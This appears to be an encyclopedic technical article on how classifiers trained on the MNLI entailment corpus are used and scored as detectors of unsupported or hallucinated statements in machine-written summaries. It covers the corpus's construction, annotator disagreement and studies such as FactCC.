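# MNLI and the detection of factual errors in generated text

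## Entailment, factual support and how error detectors are scored

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. Researchers use it to test how well a program handles the meaning of sentences. The Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), released in 2017, is one of the largest collections of examples, with 433,000 labelled sentence pairs. Since 2019, researchers have also used classifiers trained on such pairs to find statements in machine-written text that the source document does not support. The rationale is that everything in a good summary should follow from the original article, so a program that can judge whether one text follows from another should be able to spot a bad summary.

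### The three labels

An NLI example has two parts. The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the statement to judge against it. The answer is one of three labels, which *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) illustrates by setting three hypotheses against one premise, "Two dogs are running through a field":

- **Entailment**: if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis. "There are animals outdoors."
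- **Contradiction**: if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be false. "The dogs are sitting on the couch."
- **Neutral**: the premise does not settle the matter. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."

The labels follow the judgment of an ordinary reader, who assumes that both sentences describe the same scene and uses normal knowledge of the world. This standard is much weaker than formal proof. Strictly speaking, the field might be under a stadium roof, and the dogs on the couch might be two other dogs.

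Entailment is also directional. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the animals might not be dogs or might not be running. This makes entailment suitable for checking summaries, which leave things out. An article should entail its summary, but the summary will almost never entail the article.

### From a pretrained model to an entailment classifier

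The usual recipe comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. BERT is a neural network that its makers at Google first trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, largely by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. This stage, pretraining, involves no entailment labels. A second and much shorter stage, fine-tuning, turns the network into a classifier:

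1. The premise and the hypothesis go in together as one sequence. A special marker stands at the front, a separator divides the two texts, and every token (a word or a piece of one) carries a tag for the text it belongs to.
2. The network processes the whole sequence at once, so that its representation of each word in the hypothesis can draw on every word of the premise. At the end, the marker at the front has become a list of numbers that stands for the pair as a whole. In the smaller version of BERT the list has 768 entries.
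3. A new output layer multiplies this list by a table of weights and produces three scores, one per label.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

If the three scores are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the probability of label $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

Scores of 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction, for instance, become probabilities of 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. During fine-tuning, the classifier processes labelled pairs in batches. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts all the weights in the network, along with those in the new layer, to raise the probability of the correct labels.

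The new layer of the smaller BERT has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, while the whole network has 110 million. Nearly all of the weights therefore start from pretraining, but the classifier learns what counts as "entailment" entirely from the labelled pairs, and it can learn any oddities in those pairs too. Softmax also doesn't guarantee that the percentages match real frequencies. Among pairs that a classifier scores at 79% for entailment, the share of real entailments may be a good deal higher or lower.

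An MNLI classifier is a pretrained model fine-tuned only on MNLI. Many published detectors add other training data, so their results do not show what MNLI alone can do. Input length is also a constraint. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, as *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) notes, and a news article can easily be longer.

### Entailment as a test of support

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) took up the idea that a source document should entail all the information in its summary. The source, meaning the document or evidence used to check the generated text, serves as the premise, and a generated sentence serves as the hypothesis. The score is the classifier's probability of entailment. A high score suggests that the source supports the sentence, and a low score is a reason to flag it.

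One of their examples shows why checking for entailment might work better than cruder checks. The source reports that Prince George could soon become an older brother, because the duchess is due to give birth to her second child in April. A summarisation system shortened this to "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". Every word is in the source, so a check that counts shared words would pass the summary, but a classifier that really judged entailment would reject it.

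The three NLI labels do not carry over unchanged to detecting factual errors in summaries. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) includes an MNLI pair whose premise is about 8 million in relief for emergency housing. The hypothesis adds that the money was still not enough to solve the problem, and the correct label is neutral. If a summariser wrote that hypothesis about an article that mentioned only the relief, the article would not support its claim that the money fell short. Falke and colleagues note in a footnote that information absent from the document is neutral in NLI terms but should not appear in a summary.

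Entailed text therefore counts as supported, and neutral or contradicted text counts as unsupported. The three probabilities add up to one, so the score for unsupported is one minus the probability of entailment. In the softmax example above, the pair would score 78.6% for supported and 21.4% for unsupported.

Merging neutral and contradiction apparently loses little useful information. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) built a summary checker from entailment classifiers and compared versions that used different subsets of the three probabilities. With an MNLI classifier, using the contradiction probability as well as the entailment probability raised balanced accuracy (defined below) by 0.4 percentage points. The same change raised it by 1.0 point with one classifier trained on other data and lowered it by 0.4 points with another.

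Merging the labels is cruder outside summarisation. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that converts 11 existing datasets to yes-or-no labels for consistency with a source, counts both "refuted" and "not enough information" as inconsistent. One of the datasets, a set of chatbot replies called BEGIN, divides its neutral examples into hallucinations, off-topic replies and generic replies, all of which become inconsistent in the conversion. A detector therefore loses marks for accepting a generic reply that asserts nothing false, just as it does for accepting a fabricated date.

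### Faithful to the source, true of the world

Text is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a source article that mistakenly calls Taylor Swift's album "1989" "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful but not factual, while one that silently corrects the title is factual but not faithful. A summary that leaves the title out can be both faithful and factual.

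An entailment classifier that compares a text with a source tests whether the text is faithful to that source. It tests factuality only to the extent that the source is correct, and a true statement that the source omits looks the same as a false one. *TRUE* adopts this strict standard deliberately, because agreement with a given text is better defined than truth in general, which depends on what the person judging knows and believes. The field's terminology can obscure this distinction. *TRUE* itself uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably, so a detector of "factual" errors may never have been trained or tested on whether statements are true of the world.

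A hallucination is generated content that is not supported by the source or, where there is no source, by facts about the world. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark unsupported passages in summaries of BBC articles. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not contain. One article concerned Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival. A system that wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" produced an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentions Khan but not the former office. A system that introduced somebody called "Nigel" produced an extrinsic one.

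Another system placed the contest in 2016. The year was correct, and a human journalist's summary also gave it, but the article did not, so the addition was true but unsupported. A reader who knew when the article appeared could have worked out the year from its statement that the current mayor will step down "next year". How much background knowledge a reader may use before "entailed" becomes "added" is a matter of judgement that no classifier can settle.

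Researchers disagree about whether such additions are errors, as Maynez and colleagues report. They would accept an addition if it is true and improves the summary. Laban and colleagues count every unsupported addition as an inconsistency, partly because earlier work had found that most of what summarisers add is wrong. That policy is sensible for weak summarisers, but it becomes harsher as systems gain factual knowledge, because a larger share of their additions will be true.

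Intrinsic hallucination roughly corresponds to the contradiction label, and extrinsic hallucination to the neutral one. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) comes close to equating them when it defines intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as additions that nobody can verify against it. The original examples do not quite fit, however. The sentence about Khan is classed as intrinsic, but the BBC article neither confirms nor denies that he was once mayor, which would make the sentence neutral. The difference has no effect on a detector that merges the two labels.

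More recent papers have also changed what "extrinsic" means. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is not grounded in the model's training data. By that definition, the year 2016 might not be a hallucination if the training data included the news. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) connects the shifting definitions to the move from specific tasks, such as summarisation, to open-ended generation, and warns that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. Two papers that report results on extrinsic hallucination may therefore have tested different things.

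### Scoring a detector

If 850 of 1,000 generated sentences are supported and 150 are not, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 85% but finds none of the errors. This mix is realistic. In FactCC, one of the six test sets that Laban and colleagues use, 85.0% of the summaries are consistent with their source.

Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by working out accuracy separately for supported and unsupported sentences and then averaging the two:

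$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported sentences passed}}{\text{all supported sentences}} + \frac{\text{unsupported sentences flagged}}{\text{all unsupported sentences}}\right)$$

For the detector that flags nothing, this gives ½ (850/850 + 0/150) = 50%. A detector that flags everything also gets 50%, and so, on average, does a coin toss. Compare a detector that does some work, catching 70% of the unsupported sentences at the price of wrongly flagging 20% of the supported ones:

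| | Flags nothing | Catches 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, passed | 850 | 680 |
| Supported, wrongly flagged | 0 | 170 |
| Unsupported, flagged | 0 | 105 |
| Unsupported, missed | 150 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 78.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

Balanced accuracy ranks the detectors correctly, whereas ordinary accuracy puts the useless one first. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because it also allows comparison between datasets with very different shares of consistent summaries, which range from 6.6% to 90.6% across their six datasets.

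A detector with 75% balanced accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms. The one in the table flags 275 sentences, of which only 105 (38%) are real errors. If the mix were reversed to 150 supported and 850 unsupported sentences, the same detector would flag 625, of which 595 (95%) would be real errors, and its balanced accuracy would still be 75%.

Balanced accuracy also requires a threshold, a probability of entailment below which the detector flags a sentence. The other common measure, ROC AUC, needs no threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that the detector gives a random supported example a higher score than a random unsupported one. Suppose two supported sentences score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones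 score 0.7 and 0.2. The supported sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the ROC AUC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. Papers often multiply the figure by 100, which makes it easy to mistake for a percentage of correct verdicts.

Google's *Classification*, a lesson in an online course on machine learning, recommends ROC AUC for comparing models as long as the dataset is roughly balanced, but many collections of generated text are not. A detector can also have a high ROC AUC even if its threshold is badly chosen. If it gives every supported sentence 0.98 and every unsupported sentence 0.97, its ROC AUC is a perfect 1.0, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing and has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Laban and colleagues avoid this by choosing a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled examples kept separate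 from the test set. Their balanced accuracies therefore describe a detector already adjusted to each dataset, and a user with no labelled examples should expect somewhat worse results.

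## How MNLI was built and what a score on it measures

An MNLI classifier learns what counts as entailment from sentences that crowd workers were paid to write. Williams and colleagues designed MNLI to improve on an earlier corpus, Stanford NLI (SNLI), whose premises are all image captions. Captions describe visible scenes in short, concrete sentences, so many kinds of language hardly appear in them. Modal verbs such as "might" appear in 28% of MNLI's development pairs and verbs of belief such as "think" in 19%, but each appears in fewer than 1% of SNLI's.

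### From one premise to three hypotheses

The premises come from ten genres of written and spoken English. The Open American National Corpus, a free collection of texts, supplied nine: face-to-face conversations, telephone calls, government documents, fundraising letters, the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, articles from the magazine Slate, travel guides, and short pieces on language from the periodical Verbatim. The tenth is fiction by writers such as Agatha Christie and Isaac Asimov.

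The pairs took shape in three steps:

1. The researchers drew one sentence from a text, with almost no editing, to serve as the premise.
2. A crowd worker read it and wrote three new sentences about the same situation or event: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses.
3. For development and test pairs only, four other workers each chose a label for the finished pair. The official or "gold" label is the one that at least three of the five people chose, counting the writer.

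Some pairs are plain paraphrases. In one premise, from the 11 September report, a controller in Boston received a third transmission from American 11 at 8:34. The hypothesis drops the time and changes "received" to "got", and all four checkers chose entailment. Other pairs are harder to judge. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", a worker wrote "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Three checkers chose neutral, which is the gold label, and the fourth chose entailment.

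The training set has 392,702 pairs from five genres: fiction, government, Slate, telephone and travel. The development set, used for tuning, and the test set, used for final scoring, each have 20,000 pairs, with 2,000 from each of ten genres. Half of the pairs in each of these two sets are "matched", which means they come from the five training genres, and the rest are "mismatched", from five genres that are not in the training set.

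All five people agreed on 58.2% of the checked pairs. The majority confirmed the writer's label for 92.6% of the pairs and overruled it for 5.6%. The remaining 1.8% had no majority, and standard evaluations leave them out. Nobody checked the training pairs, so each has only its writer's label. If the writers were equally reliable there, a majority would not confirm about 7% of the training labels, or some 29,000.

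### What the design means for error detection

MNLI premises are usually single sentences. They average 22.3 words and the longest has 401, while a news article often has several hundred. Fine-tuning on MNLI therefore gives a classifier little training in finding the one relevant sentence among many irrelevant ones, which is why much later work concerns how to divide the source.

The workers who wrote MNLI's hypotheses made some false on purpose, usually by writing a new sentence rather than editing the premise. Only 0.9% of the hypotheses differ from their premise just by leaving words out, and only 1.2% by adding, replacing or moving a single word. MNLI therefore contains few examples of the errors a summariser can make by slightly altering its source, as in the sentence that has Prince George giving birth. The workers' habits also left patterns in the hypotheses, called artefacts, that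 reveal the label even without the premise.

The labels can also rest on facts that the premise does not state, because the instructions told workers to use both the line of text and "what you know about the world". For example, a reader must know that lacto-vegetarians eat dairy products to see that the hypothesis about cheese does not contradict its premise. Using outside knowledge in this way is a reasonable model of how people read, but it conflicts with the strict standard that many summary checkers apply. A classifier that has learned to fill gaps as MNLI's workers did may accept the unsupported year in the summary about the London mayoral contest.

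The mix of labels is also artificial. Every worker wrote one sentence of each kind, so the three labels are about equally common. When a detector merges neutral with contradiction, about two-thirds of its training pairs are therefore unsupported, a far larger share than in a test set such as FactCC. This is another reason not to take an MNLI classifier's probabilities at face value.

### Scores from 2017 to the human estimate

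The score on MNLI is accuracy over the three labels. Always choosing the most common label gives about 36%. The strongest baseline that Williams and colleagues tried, a neural network called ESIM that compares the words of the two sentences directly, reached about 72%. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI when trained on SNLI, so MNLI was much harder.

*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a public competition that followed in the same year. The competition was meant to test how well a system could represent the meaning of a single sentence, so each entry had to turn the premise and the hypothesis into separate lists of numbers before comparing them. All five teams beat the baseline that also encoded the sentences separately, and the best entry, a combination of several networks, reached 74.9% on both halves of the test set.

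The organisers were surprised that no system did much worse on the mismatched genres. Changes of topic and style evidently matter little to these classifiers. But the hypotheses in all ten genres came from the same writing task, so the result does not show that a classifier would do as well on machine-written sentences. The organisers also tagged 1,000 development pairs by the skills they require. On pairs that call for reasoning about quantities or times, one of the top systems scored 33% in the matched genres and 46% in the mismatched ones, not far from guessing. These figures are rough because only 3% of the matched pairs and 8% of the mismatched pairs have this tag. Still, the weakness matters because wrong numbers and dates are among the errors that a summary checker most needs to catch.

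Pretraining produced the largest gain in accuracy. The larger version of BERT scored 86.7% on matched pairs and 85.9% on mismatched ones. When Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned it on only 5,000 of the 393,000 MNLI training pairs in *Human vs. Muppet*, it still reached about 76%, more than any 2017 entry scored with the full set. Much of what an MNLI classifier can do therefore comes from pretraining, although the last ten points required hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs.

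MNLI was by then part of GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a successor to BERT, says researchers used MNLI more often than any other GLUE task to track the progress of pretrained models. The table adds later scores to figures from the two 2017 papers and from Nangia and Bowman. The DeBERTa score is the leaderboard entry given in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021). The single figures for RoBERTa and T5, two other pretrained models, come from *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026).

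| System | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 36.5% | 35.6% |
| ESIM (2017) | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| Best RepEval entry (2017) | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| BERT, larger version (2018) | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 90.2% | |
| T5 (2019) | 92.2% | |
| DeBERTa (leaderboard) | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Human estimate for GLUE | 92.0% | 92.8% |

The human estimate is the accuracy of a majority vote, which is probably higher than that of one person working alone. Nangia and Bowman had five crowd workers label each of at most 500 test pairs, after practising on 20 examples, and compared the majority label with the gold label. In MNLI itself, individual labels match the gold label 88.7% of the time, and even that figure is slightly inflated, because each of those labels counted towards the gold label. RoBERTa had thus overtaken the typical individual by 2019. With 500 pairs, sampling error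 alone is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the test cannot rank T5, DeBERTa and the human majority vote. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines of this kind are unreliable, and notes that some of those in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, rest on only 100 examples per task.

### When readers disagree about the label

A classifier can lose points on MNLI because it misinterprets a sentence or because the gold label is only one of several defensible answers. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tried to separate real disagreement among annotators from carelessness. They took 100 pairs from each of five NLI datasets, including MNLI, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained,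 with an average of 39 ratings each.

If there is one true answer and people merely make random slips, the ratings should form a single hump around it. If readers divide into camps, the ratings should form two humps, which should reappear in ratings that the researchers held back. For most pairs one hump was enough. For about 20%, a second hump held more than a fifth of the weight, and across the data the models that allowed several humps generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as those that allowed only one. Many disagreements are therefore stable, and asking more people will not remove them.

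In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more in their ratings when they were shown more context. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for two words, 0.41 for two sentences containing those words, and 0.56 for a full paragraph and a sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory, and part of the rise may be because longer texts are more tiring to judge. Still, the result doesn't suggest that using a whole article as the premise would make the labels clearer.

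The study also gives some evidence about MNLI's unchecked training labels, because its pairs came from the training sets. Only 71% of the MNLI labels matched the new majority. Part of the mismatch must come from converting slider positions into three labels, but the figure suggests that the 7% estimated above may be too low.

A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, looked at the most doubtful part of the development set. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes the 1,599 matched pairs on which only three of the original five people had chosen the gold label. They collected 100 new labels for each pair from workers who had passed a test, and they kept monitoring those workers. The majority label changed on 31.8% of the pairs, or 5.1% of the whole matched development set.

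Some of the original labels seem to have been decided by chance. In one premise, a character sees Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that Adrin is preparing to fire them. The original vote was three to two for neutral, but 94 of the 100 new readers chose entailment. Other pairs still divide readers when 100 people label them. In one, a group of men go for a drink and find a striking blonde woman at the bar, and the hypothesis is that they "didn't appreciate" her figure. Of the 100 readers, 56 chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral.

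Readers disagree for several reasons. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examined 450 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and found that at least 80 of the 100 readers agree on some, while others clearly have no single answer. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to doubt about whether the two sentences concern the same thing. If one sentence has a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other has a boat sinking in the Atlantic, the label depends on whether they are about the same boat. That doubt should arise less often with summaries, since a summary is about the events in its article. But the same paper finds that changes in the majority label are especially common between entailment and neutral, which is the boundary an error detector uses to separate supported from unsupported text.

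These numbers allow a rough estimate of the highest accuracy worth aiming for. Imagine a classifier that always gives the label most of 100 readers would choose. On the 1,599 doubtful pairs it would match the gold label 68.2% of the time. Suppose it also matched every one of the other 8,216 gold labels in the matched development set. Its accuracy would be

$$\frac{0.682 \times 1{,}599 + 8{,}216}{9{,}815} \approx 94.8\%$$

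The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because some four-to-one votes would also change. To score much above 95%, a classifier would have to predict how the choice of five workers affected a pair's label. The test set comes from the same process, so its ceiling should be similar. Systems that score 92% therefore have little room to improve.

Classifiers still get some pairs wrong when most people can agree on the answer. Nie and colleagues tested nine pretrained models that they had fine-tuned on MNLI and SNLI together. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, which fits the idea that most remaining errors are matters of opinion. But when a second group of 100 people labeled 200 of the doubtful MNLI pairs, their majority label matched the first group's 86% of the time, while the best classifier matched it 64% of the time.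 Nangia and Bowman also found a gap on test pairs where their five workers were unanimous. In the mismatched genres, the human score on these pairs was 99.2% and BERT's was 90.8%.

The probabilities are also a poor guide to how readers would divide. On the doubtful MNLI pairs, all nine models' probabilities were about as far from the human distribution as a flat guess of one-third per label. A detector's entailment score of 0.6 therefore does not mean that 60% of readers would accept the sentence.

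### Large language models on MNLI

General-purpose language models can attempt NLI without fine-tuning, given an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples in the prompt, but their developers have seldom reported how well they do. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that among the papers announcing major models, only GPT-3's gave any NLI score. They tested six base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on five older NLI benchmarks, including MNLI, to see whether the benchmarks had become too easy to be useful.

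The models did poorly on MNLI with no examples in the prompt. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The benchmark still separated strong models from weak ones. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 70-billion one, which scored higher than the 8-billion one. The best models reached 80–90% on the easier benchmarks. Because MNLI has been public for years, Madaan and colleagues also checked whether its text had leaked into the training data. They found overlaps, probably because the premises come from public sources, but the overlaps did not raise the scores.

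Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, sorted more recent results for several models by how many of the original five people had chosen the gold label, which shows where the models differ. The "single reader" column is based on the assumption that if three in five people chose a label, another person would have a 60% chance of choosing it.

| Votes for gold label | Matched pairs | Single reader | Mistral | Mistral Large | Sonnet |
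|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1,599 | 60% | 50% | 59% | 61% |
| 4 of 5 | 2,457 | 80% | 63% | 75% | 78% |
| 5 of 5 | 5,759 | 100% | 69% | 87% | 89% |

Anthropic's Sonnet appears to do as well as a person on the doubtful pairs, where it scores only 11 points above the weakest model. The gap widens to 20 points on the unanimous pairs, but Sonnet's answer still differs from the one all five people gave 11% of the time. Weighted by the number of pairs, its overall accuracy is about 82%, lower than BERT's in 2018.

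Dikaios and colleagues reported similar accuracy in November 2026 for five small models trained to follow instructions, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. With the best prompt for each model, accuracy ranged from 50.4% for Llama 3.2 to 80.9% for Gemma 2. Results can change sharply with the prompt. Phi-4-mini reached 80.7% with 15 examples in the prompt but gave almost every pair the same label with only one. Dikaios and colleagues conclude that small models still cannot compete with fine-tuned classifiers such as DeBERTa. They also note that few MNLI results exist for newer models, so there is little evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

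The comparison with fine-tuned classifiers is not quite fair, because Gemma 2 was given only 15 examples and the classifiers were trained on 392,702. Gemma 2 still did better with 15 examples than BERT did after fine-tuning on 5,000. Part of what classifiers learn from the larger set is MNLI's own conventions, such as how likely a statement must be before it counts as entailed rather than neutral.

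Madaan and colleagues found signs of this when they read 40 of the MNLI errors made by the largest Llama model. Every one involved some ambiguity. In one example, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign "the best". The model's output was entailment, which 66 of the 100 readers in ChaosNLI also chose, but the gold label is neutral, so the output counts as wrong.

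The pattern holds across the doubtful pairs. When the new majority labels replace the old ones, the largest Llama's accuracy rises from 64.0% to 69.7%, and four of the other five models in the study also improve. All nine fine-tuned classifiers that Nie and colleagues tested become less accurate, with the best, RoBERTa, dropping from 67.4% to 63.5%. On these pairs, the best fine-tuned classifiers predict MNLI's labels better than the largest Llama does, but Llama is better at predicting what most readers think. Somebody choosing a model to check summaries would want the one that better predicts readers' judgments, so a ranking by MNLI score can put the wrong model first.

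## An MNLI classifier applied unchanged to generated summaries

In 2019 and 2020, several groups used classifiers trained on MNLI, with no further training, to judge machine-written summaries of news articles. Two concluded that the classifiers transferred poorly to this task. A third found that entailment tracked human judgments better than any other automatic measure it tried. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups tested the classifiers on quite different tasks.

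### Choosing among candidate summaries

Falke and colleagues first measured how often summarisers make factual errors. They used CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles whose bullet-point highlights serve as model summaries, and had nine crowd workers check what three systems had written for 100 of the articles. A summary counted as wrong if it contained any incorrect sentence. The system that stayed closest to its source's wording got 8% of its summaries wrong, and the two that rephrased more got 25% and 26% wrong. Typical errors attributed an action to the wrong subject. For example, one article reported that England's first-choice right-back was set to leave Liverpool after six years, but the summary reported that England's Premier League clubs were leaving.

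Summarisers of this kind build many versions of a summary in parallel and normally output the most probable one. Falke and colleagues kept the alternatives and used an entailment classifier to choose among them:

1. The classifier scores every sentence of a candidate summary against every sentence of the article.
2. Each summary sentence keeps only its highest entailment probability, because one supporting sentence in the article is enough.
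3. The average of these probabilities is the candidate's score, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the new summary.

For a candidate $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and an article $D$ with sentences $d$, the score is

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,\max_{d \in D}\, P(d \text{ entails } s_j)$$

They tested re-ranking on 200 articles with five candidate summaries each, after crowd workers had labelled all 1,000 summaries for correctness. For 107 of the articles, the candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. The summariser's own first choice was wrong for 45 of these 107 articles (42.1%). Re-ranking with BERT trained on MNLI cut the number to 30 (28.0%), replacing 25 wrong summaries with correct ones and 10 correct summaries with wrong ones. Re-ranking could not change the result for the other 93 articles, so the net gain was 15 more correct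 summaries out of 200.

The study tested five classifiers, including BERT. Two of the others were trained on SNLI's image captions instead of MNLI. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Classifier | Training data | Wrong first choices | Corrected | Spoiled | Sentence pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (summariser's own order) | | 42.1% | | | |
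| DA | SNLI | 51.4% | 13 | 23 | 42.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3% | 23 | 20 | 32.4% |
| SSE | MNLI | 45.8% | 18 | 22 | 37.3% |
| InferSent | MNLI | 38.3% | 24 | 20 | 41.3% |
| BERT | MNLI | 28.0% | 25 | 10 | 35.9% |
| People | | | | | 16.1% |

Only BERT's improvement is hard to explain by chance. If re-ranking were equally likely to help or harm, a split as uneven as BERT's 25 to 10 would occur about 2% of the time, while one as uneven as 24 to 20 would be common.

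Falke and colleagues then ran a trial on the test set, re-ranking all 100 of the summariser's candidates for each article, and the share of wrong summaries rose from 26% to 29%. They used ESIM trained on SNLI, because the fine-tuned BERT was not yet available when the workers checked the summaries, so the result does not show a failure of MNLI. Nobody tested BERT in the same way. ESIM's net gain in the first experiment had been only three summaries. In the trial it corrected 11 summaries and spoiled 14, a difference that could easily be chance.

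The second experiment avoided the complications of whole summaries by testing single sentences. Falke and colleagues took 373 sentences from the articles and paired each with two generated sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A classifier failed on a pair if it scored the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one. BERT failed on 35.9% of the pairs and people failed on 16.1%. ESIM did slightly better than BERT, although it was not trained on MNLI.

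One pair shows how BERT can pass this test and still be of little use as a checker. According to the source, a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife has been opened for inspection, a day after his death. The correct sentence says whom the home was built for. The incorrect one reads "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". BERT gave the correct sentence an entailment probability of 99% and the incorrect one 96%, so the pair counts as a success because the correct sentence scored higher. But if BERT had to judge each sentence separately, any threshold below 96% would accept both. Every word of the incorrect sentence also appears in the source, and Falke and colleagues suspected that classifiers were relying on shared words, one of the shortcuts that MNLI training can leave in place.

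### Accepting or rejecting a sentence

The most discouraging result came from a test that judged summary sentences separately. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built the FactCC test set from 503 summary sentences produced by ten systems. They labelled the sentences themselves, checking each against its CNN/Daily Mail article, because crowd workers had agreed too little to be reliable. BERT trained on MNLI reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. BERT trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, reached 52.1%.

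Their own model, also called FactCC, used the same version of BERT but reached 74.2%. Its training data contained no human labels. Kryściński and colleagues had studied the errors that summarisers make and wrote rules to imitate them:

1. A program picks a sentence at random from a news article. Unchanged, the sentence is a consistent example.
2. A translation system turns the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. The result is a paraphrase, which also counts as consistent.
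3. Other rules change the meaning of these sentences. They add or remove a "not", exchange one pronoun for another, or replace a name or number with a different one from the same article. In one example, a $12.6 million debt becomes a $3.45 million debt. The results count as inconsistent.
4. The program duplicates or deletes a few words at random, so that the model learns to tolerate clumsy writing. This step leaves the label unchanged.

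The rules produced 1,003,355 examples, split almost evenly between the two labels. This training data had three advantages over MNLI. It imitated summarisers' errors, its articles came from the same collection as the test articles, and each example paired a sentence with a whole article, as in the test. The 23-point gap therefore does not show which of these advantages mattered.

Kryściński and colleagues removed all the neutral pairs from MNLI before training the baseline, to match the two labels of their own data. This unusual step also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because it learned to tell entailment from contradiction but had no examples of statements that the premise neither supports nor contradicts. Many unsupported additions are statements of this kind.

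A later experiment suggests that including the neutral pairs would not have made the classifier accurate. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks*, Mishra, Patel and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on MNLI with the neutral and contradiction labels merged, and tuned the threshold on FactCC's development set. With whole articles as premises, the classifier's balanced accuracy on the same test set was 51.9%. When they split the articles into sentences and combined the scores, the same classifier reached 69.9%. The main problem was apparently the length of the premises. FactCC's articles average 546 words, while MNLI's premises average 22.

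The advantage of the rule-made data is also much smaller when the premises are single sentences. On Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, the FactCC model put 30.0% in the wrong order, compared with 35.9% for their BERT model. Most of the errors the FactCC model missed were violations of common sense, which are easy for people to notice but hard to produce by rule.

### Tracking human judgments

Maynez and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion using a different kind of summary. Their articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC articles in which each summary is the single sentence the journalist wrote as an introduction. Three trained annotators marked the hallucinations in summaries that four systems and the journalists had written for 500 articles. A summary counted as faithful unless all three annotators marked at least one word in common. Even by this lenient standard, only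 21% to 27% of each system's summaries were faithful.

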